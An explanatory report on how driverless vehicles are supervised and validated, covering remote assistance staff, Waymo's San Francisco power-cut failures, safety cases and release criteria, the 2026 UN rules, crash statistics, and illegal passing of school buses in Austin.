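Boeing's tests of MCAS did not reproduce the alarms that pilots faced in the accidents. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the unwanted movement of the stabiliser, but not the sensor failure that could cause it. In the accidents, that failure also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within seconds. A better test would have injected the false sensor reading and let the resulting alarms sound, with pilots who didn't know what was coming.

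### Better monitoring, or no human in the loop

Some safety experts want better driver monitoring. After a fatal Autopilot crash in California, the NTSB called for performance standards for driver monitoring systems. Others think that people will never supervise well and that developers should stop relying on them for safety. Google, whose car project became Waymo, took this view after lending highway-assistance cars to employees around 2013. Cameras recorded the employees using their phones, putting on make-up and sleeping, and the company gave up on the product.

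Suppose, with invented figures, that a car needs help once every 10,000 kilometres, and that an attentive driver misses 1% of these events while an inattentive one misses 50%. If drivers are inattentive 20% of the time, they miss 10.8% of the events. Monitoring that reduces inattention to 5% of the time lowers this to 3.5%, which prevents about two thirds of the crashes if every missed event causes one. To match that crash rate without a driver, the software would have to need help 29 times less often.

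Now suppose the software becomes 10 times better, so every driver stops paying attention. They miss half of the remaining events, but the number of crashes still falls by more than half. Better automation can therefore make driving safer even when drivers pay less attention, though critics of hands-off systems sometimes imply otherwise. But the benefit is much smaller than it would be if drivers stayed as attentive as before, and a manufacturer who assumes they will stay attentive will overestimate it.

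A team should decide which events to leave to a person based on how much time that person would have to respond. When a pedestrian steps out just ahead of the car, the driver has too little time for better monitoring to help much. A driver travelling at 130 km/h towards a motorway exit 2 kilometres away has nearly a minute, and asking the driver to take over has little downside if the car can stop safely when nobody responds.

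Regulators are keeping two pilots in airliner cockpits, even though pilots often have more time than drivers to respond to a problem. EASA studied whether one pilot could fly alone during cruise while the other rested. It concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, this could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A second pilot can notice that the first has fallen asleep or misunderstood the automation, which no driver-monitoring camera can yet do reliably.

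## Remote staff who help or stop driverless vehicles

A robotaxi has no driver on board to take over. When its software cannot determine what to do, the person who helps may be in an office in another state or on another continent.

### Monitoring, assisting and driving

Remote staff do three different jobs, and what happens when the link fails depends on which one they are doing.

| Job | What the remote person does | Who steers and brakes | If the link fails |
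|---|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | Watches the fleet for stuck or damaged vehicles | Vehicle | The vehicle drives on, but nobody notices if it gets into trouble |
| Remote assistance | Answers a question or suggests a path | Vehicle | The vehicle decides alone, waits or pulls over |
| Remote driving | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Person | The vehicle has to stop itself at once |

Delay matters most in remote driving. If the video takes 0.15 seconds to reach the remote driver and the command takes as long to come back, a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time, plus the distance it covers while the driver reacts. Remote assistance tolerates more delay because the vehicle continues to monitor the road. Aurora (2026), whose driverless trucks can receive remote advice but cannot be driven remotely, requires a truck to stay safe even if nobody responds, for example by pulling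 off the freeway.

### A question about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin came upon a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes what happened:

1. The car stopped. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended, so Texas law required traffic to wait.
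2. The car sent remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
4. The car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

There was no crash. Four human drivers had already passed the bus, and a fifth followed the Waymo car. A month earlier, Waymo had told NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update, after the regulator began investigating similar incidents. But better driving software doesn't help much if the car then acts on a wrong answer from remote staff.

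Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, and they can certainly check a suggested path. In one of the company's examples, a car delays taking a suggested route because it has detected a cyclist about to cross that route. An agent's answer to a factual question is harder for the car to check. The car presumably asked about the bus because its software was unsure, so it had little basis for overruling the agent.

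A wrong "No" is also much worse than a wrong "Yes", because it endangers a child rather than wasting a minute. Suppose agents wrongly answer "No" for one loading bus in 200, and the fleet asks about 50 such buses a day. A car would then illegally pass a loading bus every four days on average. If a second agent had to confirm each "No", this would happen about once every two years at best, because both agents would see the same video and might make the same mistake.

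### What the companies disclosed

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent questions about remote staff to seven companies. Waymo replied on 17 February and Tesla on 26 March. This table combines the companies' letters with later answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey:

| Company | Where the staff work | One-way delay | Remote driving |
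|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | No |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given | As a last resort |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |
| Aurora | Pittsburgh and Coppell, Texas | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back to it | No |
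| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |

According to Waymo's letter, about 70 agents are on duty worldwide for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. Half of the agents are in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. A more experienced team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions and deals with the police. This team also has a tool that can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training.

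Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla (2026) had already told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that all its remote operators work in the United States and hold US licences. The speed limit reduces the harm an operator can do but doesn't prevent crashes. In July 2025, a remote operator drove a Tesla into a fence at 8 mph.

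Working conditions vary a lot between companies. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's staff work shifts of less than 8 hours and take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work.

Waymo says in its letter that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a person confirms it. This sounds uncomfortably like what the Cruise car did when it pulled over with a woman underneath. Waymo doesn't explain in the letter how its car would rule that out. In the Santa Monica collision, the car stayed in its lane at first. The NTSB reports that an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

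### Markey's objections

Markey's main complaint is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles get help. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests would mean little, because its cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers. Human Progress (2026) argues that 70 agents could not cover 3,000 cars unless the cars handled nearly everything themselves.

The staff numbers rule out constant remote control but would allow frequent help. Seventy agents working without a pause could answer 4,200 one-minute questions an hour. Waymo's cars together drive about 24,000 miles each hour, so that would be one answer every 6 miles, or one every mile and a half if each answer took 15 seconds. Only Waymo knows the actual rate, but it is probably well below this because the agents can't be busy all the time.

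Motional reported that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. Because this is a share of all interactions, it doesn't show whether the cars now need help less often.

Markey also objects to Waymo's use of staff abroad who have no US licence. Waymo replies that it trains them in local road rules and keeps the most complex tasks in the United States. In his report, Markey questions whether the agent in the school bus incident had a US licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither a foreign licence nor a fraction of a second's delay is a likely explanation, because the agent was in Michigan and the bus stood still with its stop arms out throughout.

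The extra tenth of a second of delay from the Philippines hardly matters when an agent needs several seconds to read a question and answer it. But the report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that lets staff drive at up to 10 mph, is one of two that gave no figure for delay.

MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) quotes Markey's warning that hostile actors could seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles. Waymo says its cars can refuse unsafe guidance, so intruders shouldn't be able to steer them into anything, but they could still give wrong answers about school buses or not respond.

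### How many people a fleet needs

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each vehicle makes one request an hour that takes one minute to answer. That is 1,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep about 17 people busy. If each vehicle made ten requests an hour, the fleet would need about 167 people.

These are averages, and a company that hired exactly 17 people would give poor service because requests arrive in bunches and some take longer than others. Under the standard assumptions for a call centre, the average wait would be nearly 3 minutes with 17 people, 6 seconds with 20, and well under a second with 25.

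Now suppose that 25 people are on duty when something raises the rate to ten requests an hour per vehicle. The staff can answer 25 requests a minute. Each vehicle now drives for only about five minutes between requests, so no more than 125 vehicles can be moving at once. Another 25 are getting an answer, and the other 850 are standing still, waiting an average of 34 minutes. Three quarters of the fleet would come to a stop in only about ten minutes.

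The seemingly comfortable margin of 25 people for a workload of 17 is no use here because all the vehicles have the same problem at the same time.

### The San Francisco power cut

Something similar happened to Waymo on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The times below come from Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026) and the city's account, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

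| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Traffic lights begin to go dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 17:00 | Requests to remote staff climb well above normal |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
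| 17:43 | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a street near a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff before going and, according to Waymo's filing, waits for the answer. When the staff fell behind that day, cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion.

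This is hard to reconcile with what Waymo later assured the Senate, that its cars resolve most requests by themselves. The statements can both be true if most requests are optional but a few require an answer. It would then be useful to know how often a car can't continue without one, but Waymo has not published that number.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these were ordinary traffic delays, and over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases where someone had to retrieve a car. It also confuses the number of stops with the number of cars when it says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

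The police and fire services also had to wait to reach Waymo. City dispatchers called its emergency hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city admits that its records are incomplete, because its staff had more urgent work than recording what the robotaxis did.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. I think the distinction is less clear, because the software made the cars wait. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early on, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. The rule was sensible for a small fleet, but it stopped working when hundreds of cars followed it at once.

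Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. In the hypothetical example, cutting requests from ten an hour back to one would help as much as hiring another 142 people.

Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, points out that some stuck robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. An agent who answers one car's question at a time can't easily do that.

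Tesla told the commission that its own cars completed every ride that day. Those cars had human drivers using driver assistance, so the comparison doesn't show how a driverless Tesla would have performed.

### Testing the remote functions

For a robotaxi, the remote-failure tests that the EU requires might cover four kinds of failure.

Testers delay the video or the remote agent's answer by half a second, then 2 seconds, then 10. If an agent approves a path while it is clear and a cyclist rides into it before the approval arrives, the car should wait. It should also discard an answer that is too old. May Mobility says its system blocks expired commands.

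Testers simulate link loss by cutting the connection at the worst moments, such as when the car is halfway across a junction, reversing around an obstacle, or accelerating under a remote driver's control. If a car at 10 mph (16 km/h) takes half a second to detect the loss and then brakes at 6 m/s², it travels about 4 metres before stopping. At 50 km/h it would travel about 23 metres, which supports Tesla's speed limit.

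To test how a car handles wrong advice from remote staff, testers suggest a path through a barrier, which the car should reject. They also give false answers to the car's questions, such as "No" to a question about a school bus with flashing lights. They should report the two results separately, because a car that rejects every dangerous path may still accept every false answer.

To test how remote staff handle simultaneous requests, testers replay a disaster in simulation with the whole fleet, and real agents answer the requests. They measure the average and longest waits, and how many cars are blocking a road. Then they repeat the test without one of the operations centres.

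In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and visited one of its sites for several days. A letter from Waymo mentions training, daily operations and the distinction between assistance and driving, but not how staff would cope with a surge in requests for help. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could take out the mobile network as well as the traffic lights, and the cars would lose contact with remote staff just when they needed the most help. San Francisco wants companies to write emergency plans and test them in joint exercises with the city.

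### What police and fire crews can do

In San Francisco, each step of moving a stuck driverless car takes a firefighter away from the fire. Firefighters first try to direct the car with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. The company's staff try to move the car remotely and, if they can't, release it so that a firefighter can drive it away.

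The city can also message companies to keep their cars out of an area. It sent two such messages about the fire near the blocked street, and 21 minutes after the first, dispatchers were still trying to get a car removed. These messages can divert cars that are on their way, but they won't move a car that is already stuck.

Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. At a hearing in March 2026, the company agreed with the city that first responders were removing too many of its cars. Moving a car by hand may also get harder, because Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a firefighter can't get in and drive it.

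The problem extended beyond the power cut. In July 2026, NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other responders, according to Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026). The article argues that regulators should know exactly what a remote helper may authorise, how the company logs each authorisation and how quickly it can withdraw that power.

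### Rules for remote staff

California has since set rules that require a company to respond to emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds, direct its vehicles to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an order, and give crews access to a manual override, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026) dates the emergency provisions to 1 July 2026.

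Another state law, SB 1246, takes effect in July 2028. Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026) reports that companies will need local technicians and can be fined if a robotaxi obstructs emergency services for more than 30 minutes. Remote drivers will have to be based in the United States and hold a US licence. But the law distinguishes remote drivers from staff who only advise, so it doesn't appear to stop Waymo from using agents in the Philippines, one of Markey's main complaints.

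Elsewhere, the rules start from different ideas of what remote staff are for:

| Place | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A remote operator may intervene but not drive; the maker must test remote failures | In force for approval of fully automated vehicles |
| Germany | A technical supervisor must be able to approve manoeuvres and switch the system off; the car must reach a minimal risk condition if the link breaks | In force; a separate ordinance has allowed some remote driving since December 2025 |
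| Great Britain | A licensed operator must detect and respond to problems when nobody on board is in charge | Act passed in 2024; full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| California | Deadlines for answering emergency crews and clearing zones; licence and location rules for remote drivers | Emergency rules since July 2026; SB 1246 from July 2028 |
| China | National guidelines of 2023 called for at least one remote safety officer per three driverless taxis | Since loosened, according to Human Progress |

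China's original ratio would require 334 people for a fleet of 1,000, twice as many as the example fleet needs at ten requests an hour. It would probably have prevented a backlog like Waymo's, but most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day and would probably stop paying attention. California instead regulates how companies respond to emergency crews and lets each company decide how many staff to employ. This is cheaper, but the company has to predict correctly how many staff it will need on its worst day.

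Germany's rule on broken links is sensible for a single car. But if a whole city lost its mobile network, every car following the rule would stop at about the same time, and remote staff could not move them.

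## Deciding on release and monitoring the vehicles in service

Simulations, track tests, trials and exercises with remote staff each provide evidence about part of the system. Before a release, someone has to combine the results and decide whether the whole vehicle is safe enough. Developers usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

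### Claims, arguments and evidence

In a safety case, a team breaks one large claim into smaller ones it can test. For the dusk fleet, a smaller claim might be that the car detects pedestrians in dark coats early enough to stop. The evidence could be 100 track crossings without a hit. The team also has to explain why this evidence supports the claim. Here that argument would be weak, because a dummy on an empty track is easier to detect than a person stepping out between parked cars.

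The team should also look for evidence against its safety case. This could be a recording in which the car failed to detect someone, or a reason to distrust a test, such as a dummy whose coat reflects more light than wool does. If the safety case includes no such evidence, the team probably didn't search thoroughly.

Op den Camp and de Gelder explain that the right evidence depends on the requirement. For a specific requirement, such as a minimum following distance, the manufacturer can list every test and its result. A general requirement, such as avoiding all reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, also needs an argument about which collisions those are. For a soft requirement, such as driving steadily enough not to confuse other road users, the manufacturer describes how the car behaves, and the authority can spot-check the test reports.

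### An update to the pedestrian detector

As an invented example, the team retrains its network with more images of dark coats and tests both versions on 10,000 pedestrians in each of two conditions:

| Condition | Missed by the old network | Missed by the new network | Share of all pedestrians the fleet meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark coat at dusk | 200 | 40 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Rain | 30 | 60 | 1 in 20 |

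The update clearly helps at dusk. But of every million pedestrians the fleet meets, the old network would miss 170 at dusk or in rain, and the new one would miss 304. Because of the rain result, the team cannot claim that the update makes the car safer overall. They could retrain the network again or release it for dry weather only.

A team in a hurry might not have repeated the rain tests for an update about dusk. This is what it should rerun:

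| Test | Rerun? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance on the track | No | The brakes and tyres are the same |
| Detection in recorded images, in all conditions | Yes | Retraining can change any result |
| Simulation that bypasses perception | No | It doesn't use the network |
| Closed-loop simulation with camera images | Yes | The car may now brake earlier or later |
| Comparison of simulated and real crossings | Yes | The new network may respond differently to synthetic images |
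| Dark-coat crossings on the track | Yes | They use the real camera and computer |
| Fault injection into the monitor | Yes, if the monitor uses the network's signals | Its alarm threshold may no longer be right |
| Remote assistance | Check the number of requests | A less certain network may ask for help more often |

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo has long made a separate decision for each release. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) required one for every software upgrade, major hardware change or significant expansion of the ODD. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe the twelve criteria that the company now uses:

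| Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and reduced those above the risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm would follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and how risky the gaps are |
| Collision avoidance | Whether the car does as well as a model of an attentive driver when others cause a conflict |
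| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops wrongly, gets stranded or delays others |
| Rules of the road | Whether it obeys traffic law, per mile or per encounter |
| Vulnerable road users | How it behaves close to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
| High severity | How it handles situations that could seriously injure someone, and how often new ones turn up |
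| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each known bug |
| Risk management | Whether someone has reviewed and approved every risk above "very low" |
| Field safety | Whether staff can find new dangers in service and suspend operations |

At Waymo, the owner of each method writes a report on the new version. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also approves the targets, which Waymo sets or reconfirms before each evaluation.

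The board decides whether and how to release a version. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, start with part of the fleet, or limit the miles driven in each city. Suppose the team predicts one serious injury per 50 million miles, but the true rate is one per 5 million. With a limit of 1 million miles before the next review, the expected number of serious injuries is 0.2, compared with 10 if the fleet drives 50 million miles before a review.

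Waymo combines the twelve results by judgement, because Favarò and colleagues think nobody can yet reduce such different risks to one number. Using judgement lets the board reject a version that is safe on average but dangerous for cyclists, but it also makes a bad result easier to excuse. Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked whole deployments, but they publish no targets, so outsiders know what Waymo measures but not which results it would reject.

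### When a company judges its own case

One objection to this process is that everyone in it works for a company that loses money when a release is late. Waymo has a separate team write its safety case so that the people who designed the methods don't also defend them. Another reviewer looks for bias, but also works for Waymo.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for evaluating autonomous products. It lists what a safety case has to address and requires both an independent assessment and indicators that test the case's claims after release. An outside assessor might ask why the rain results are missing, or why the team changed a target after seeing the data. The assessor judges whether the argument is complete and well supported, but UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate, so the company still largely decides how much risk is acceptable.

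An audit also covers only what the auditor thinks to examine. TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025, and a power cut in San Francisco overwhelmed the service that same year.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving. The UN Regulation is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) can also work in countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The vote alone doesn't bind any manufacturer. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country that has signed the underlying agreement is expected to begin adopting all or part of a GTR, or explain in writing why it can't.

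UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that the rules would enter into force within about a month, but the UN Regulation can't do so before the end of January 2027, according to the United Nations notice of 30 July. The notice still puts the regulation's number, 185, in square brackets. Guidance on interpreting both sets of rules may not be adopted until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

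Both sets of rules have four main parts, and the pedestrian update shows what each adds:

- **Safety management audit:** Auditors check how the company manages safety, for example whether it always repeats the rain tests after retraining.
- **Test evidence:** The manufacturer provides results from simulation, tracks and roads, with grounds for trusting its simulator.
- **Safety case:** The manufacturer has to explain why the car is safe enough even though the new network misses more people in rain.
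- **In-service reporting:** The manufacturer monitors the fleet and reports dangerous events, so a rise in missed pedestrians should come to light.

Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced*, 2026). This suits learned components, because a developer could train a network to pass any fixed list of tests. But two authorities could reach different decisions from the same safety case.

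### What the industry objects to

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers and suppliers in the United States, supported the GTR but raised several objections to the draft. It argued that nobody can yet measure whether a system drives as well as a "competent and careful human driver". This complaint is fair because the two driver models in UN Regulation 157 produce very different results for the same near-crashes.

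The Alliance also objected to the rule that an ADS "shall not cause collisions", because no system can meet an absolute ban. The Alliance would prefer a ban on unreasonable risk, though that is just as hard to measure.

Another objection is that the GTR regulates a company's internal processes, down to the qualifications of the people who run simulations. US safety standards have to be objective and testable, and the Alliance says that outside review would not make judgements about processes less subjective. That is true, but no existing track test can show how often a network misses people in dark coats across a whole city. Without some check on the process, a regulator would have to wait for crashes to find out.

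The draft also required a car to stay where it is after a collision until a road safety agent tells it to move. The Alliance pointed out that help can be slow to arrive in parts of the United States. The rule seems a sensible default given the Cruise crash, but it may conflict with the design of Waymo's cars, which pull over after detecting a collision.

The FIA's caution was about users, who in its view should not become responsible while the system is driving.

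### The United States and China

The United States voted for the GTR but has no federal approval process based on a safety case. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes the situation at the end of July. The agency began work on performance requirements for automated driving in March 2026. It is also changing standards written for human drivers so that, for example, a car without driving controls would no longer need windscreen wipers.

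Until those changes are complete, a manufacturer needs an exemption to sell a car that doesn't meet the current standards. NHTSA used to fix an exemption's conditions for the life of the vehicle. It can now allow only a small, slow service in one area at first, then change the conditions as the software improves or problems appear. These conditions resemble the limits that Waymo's own Safety Board sets. But a robotaxi with ordinary controls that meets the existing standards doesn't need an exemption, so the main federal checks on its driving come after release, through crash reports, investigations and recalls.

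China also voted for the GTR. Its representative said in January 2026 that the country's regulation follows the GTR draft but adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A manufacturer may therefore be able to reuse much of its safety case in China, but will probably have to meet additional requirements.

### What to watch after release

In the United States, NHTSA requires companies to report a crash if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. They must report within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or a vehicle had to be towed. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report. NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems from mid-June to the end of 2025. Its follow-up on crash reports had contributed to seven investigations and seven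 recalls by July 2026.

Under the 30-second rule, a company cannot leave a crash out of its reports merely because the software switched off just before impact. The UN rules include similar reporting, though the Alliance worries that the rules' definition of an injury could cover someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy.

A team should also compare the crashes it sees with the number it predicted before release. Suppose it predicted 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, or 7 in 10 million miles. If it counts 14 over that distance, the prediction is probably wrong, because chance alone would produce 14 or more only about 1% of the time. Crash counts are almost useless in the first million miles, though, because even if the true rate were twice the prediction, there would be a 25% chance of seeing no injury crashes.

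Teams therefore use leading indicators, which are events that happen more often than crashes and should increase before crashes do, such as hard braking, near misses, monitor alarms and late detections of pedestrians. If the team predicted 20 late detections per 100,000 miles and counts 35, it has good reason to stop the rollout after a few days, before anyone gets hurt. Late detections appear in the log because the network eventually found the pedestrian, but the log may contain nothing about pedestrians it never detected. The team needs another way to find those misses, such as re-examining the recordings with a slower, more accurate network.

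According to Ullrich and colleagues, Waymo's acceptance criteria are predictions until deployment, when the company can compare them with what happens on the road. Waymo publishes its crash rates but not the predictions it made for each version, so outsiders can't repeat this check.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 with human driving in the same parts of five metropolitan areas. The counts below come from its figures. Waymo shows confidence intervals only in charts, so the intervals here are calculated from the counts, treating the human rate as exact.

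| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |

The human figures for any injury and for injured pedestrians include an upward adjustment for crashes not reported to the police. Without it, the human figure for any injury would be about 700 crashes, and Waymo's reduction would be 74%. The human figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments include no such adjustment, although some of those crashes probably go unreported too.

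Another criticism is that the average driver is too low a standard for comparison, partly because many people drive old cars. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference. The study didn't compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers, who would be a higher standard.

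Waymo's cars are also often empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes of all companies' driverless cars with those of human-driven cars from 2021 to 2024. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human-driven cars. When Jang left out empty cars, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its airbag crashes have fallen about as much as its injury crashes. This is a good reply because Jang measured how harmful a crash is once it happens, not how often crashes happen.

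The reduction in injury crashes is 96% at intersections but only 48% for rear-end crashes. A Waymo car can't do much about an inattentive driver behind it. Jang found that in serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. Cars that brake abruptly would also get hit more often. Jang found no sign of this in rear-end crashes, but the data can't rule it out.

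Companies write the descriptions in crash reports, and their wording can make their own cars look less responsible. Jang had a language model read the descriptions and identify which vehicle struck the other. The recorded damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model recognised only 7 of these.

Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths because its cars have driven too few miles. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes or deaths over this distance. The record also combines many software versions and leaves out freeways. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

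None of these criticisms comes close to explaining an 82% reduction in injury crashes, and the insurers' independent study also found far fewer crashes. The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the same city streets. It is much weaker for freeways or snow, and it can't show that the next version will be as safe.

### The school buses

A low crash rate can also hide dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, found that Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses while children got on or off. NHTSA was already investigating after a similar event in Georgia.

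| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | Waymo tells the district that it has updated the software |
| 17 November | Waymo says the problem is fixed |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks about 19 violations in Austin, five of them after the 5 November letter |
| 1 December | The district records a 20th violation |
| 5 December | Waymo announces a recall but says the existing fix is sufficient |
| Late January 2026 | The count reaches 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta |
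| November 2026 | NHTSA opens an investigation into whether the recall worked |

The dates up to December come mainly from Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) and NHTSA's email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). The January counts come from *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

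Waymo's validation should have caught this, because school buses are common, the law is clear, and one of the twelve criteria covers traffic rules. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the cars could slow down or stop and then drive past while the bus still had its lights flashing or stop arm out. This may explain why testing missed the failure, since a test that ended when the car stopped would have recorded a pass.

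The failures may also have been rare. If Waymo's cars met 1,000 loading buses a week in Austin, 19 violations in about 13 weeks would be one in 700. A hundred staged encounters would have had an 87% chance of showing no violations. About 2,100 simulated encounters would probably have been enough to reveal one, if the simulator reproduced the buses' lights correctly. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the district in December to discuss collecting data on light patterns. This suggests that Waymo's earlier data had gaps.

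Crash reporting didn't reveal the problem either, because none of the violations involved a crash. The district found them with cameras on its buses. Waymo's logs might not have shown them, because software that fails to recognise a stop arm won't record that the car ignored one.

The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travelled to and from school, and Waymo refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The refusal came four days after the 20th violation, when Waymo already had evidence that the fix was incomplete. Its chief safety officer said he was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Even if he was right, that doesn't excuse leaving a known and fixable danger in place. Waymo's own criteria allow a partial suspension, and pausing for a few hours on school days would have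 been a small burden.

The November update probably helped, because the district recorded only about four more violations in the next two months, though those months included holidays. The update didn't solve the problem, and at least one of the later violations, on 12 January, followed a remote agent's wrong answer.

NHTSA says most of the incidents happened after the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. This doesn't match Austin's count up to January, so the agency is presumably including later incidents or other cities. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Excluding the summer holidays, that is about 20 weeks of school, in which Austin alone would have recorded nearly 30 violations at the original rate. So a change Waymo made after the recall seems to have worked, but NHTSA still has to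 establish what the change was and whether the cars now stop for every bus or just avoid the ones with cameras.
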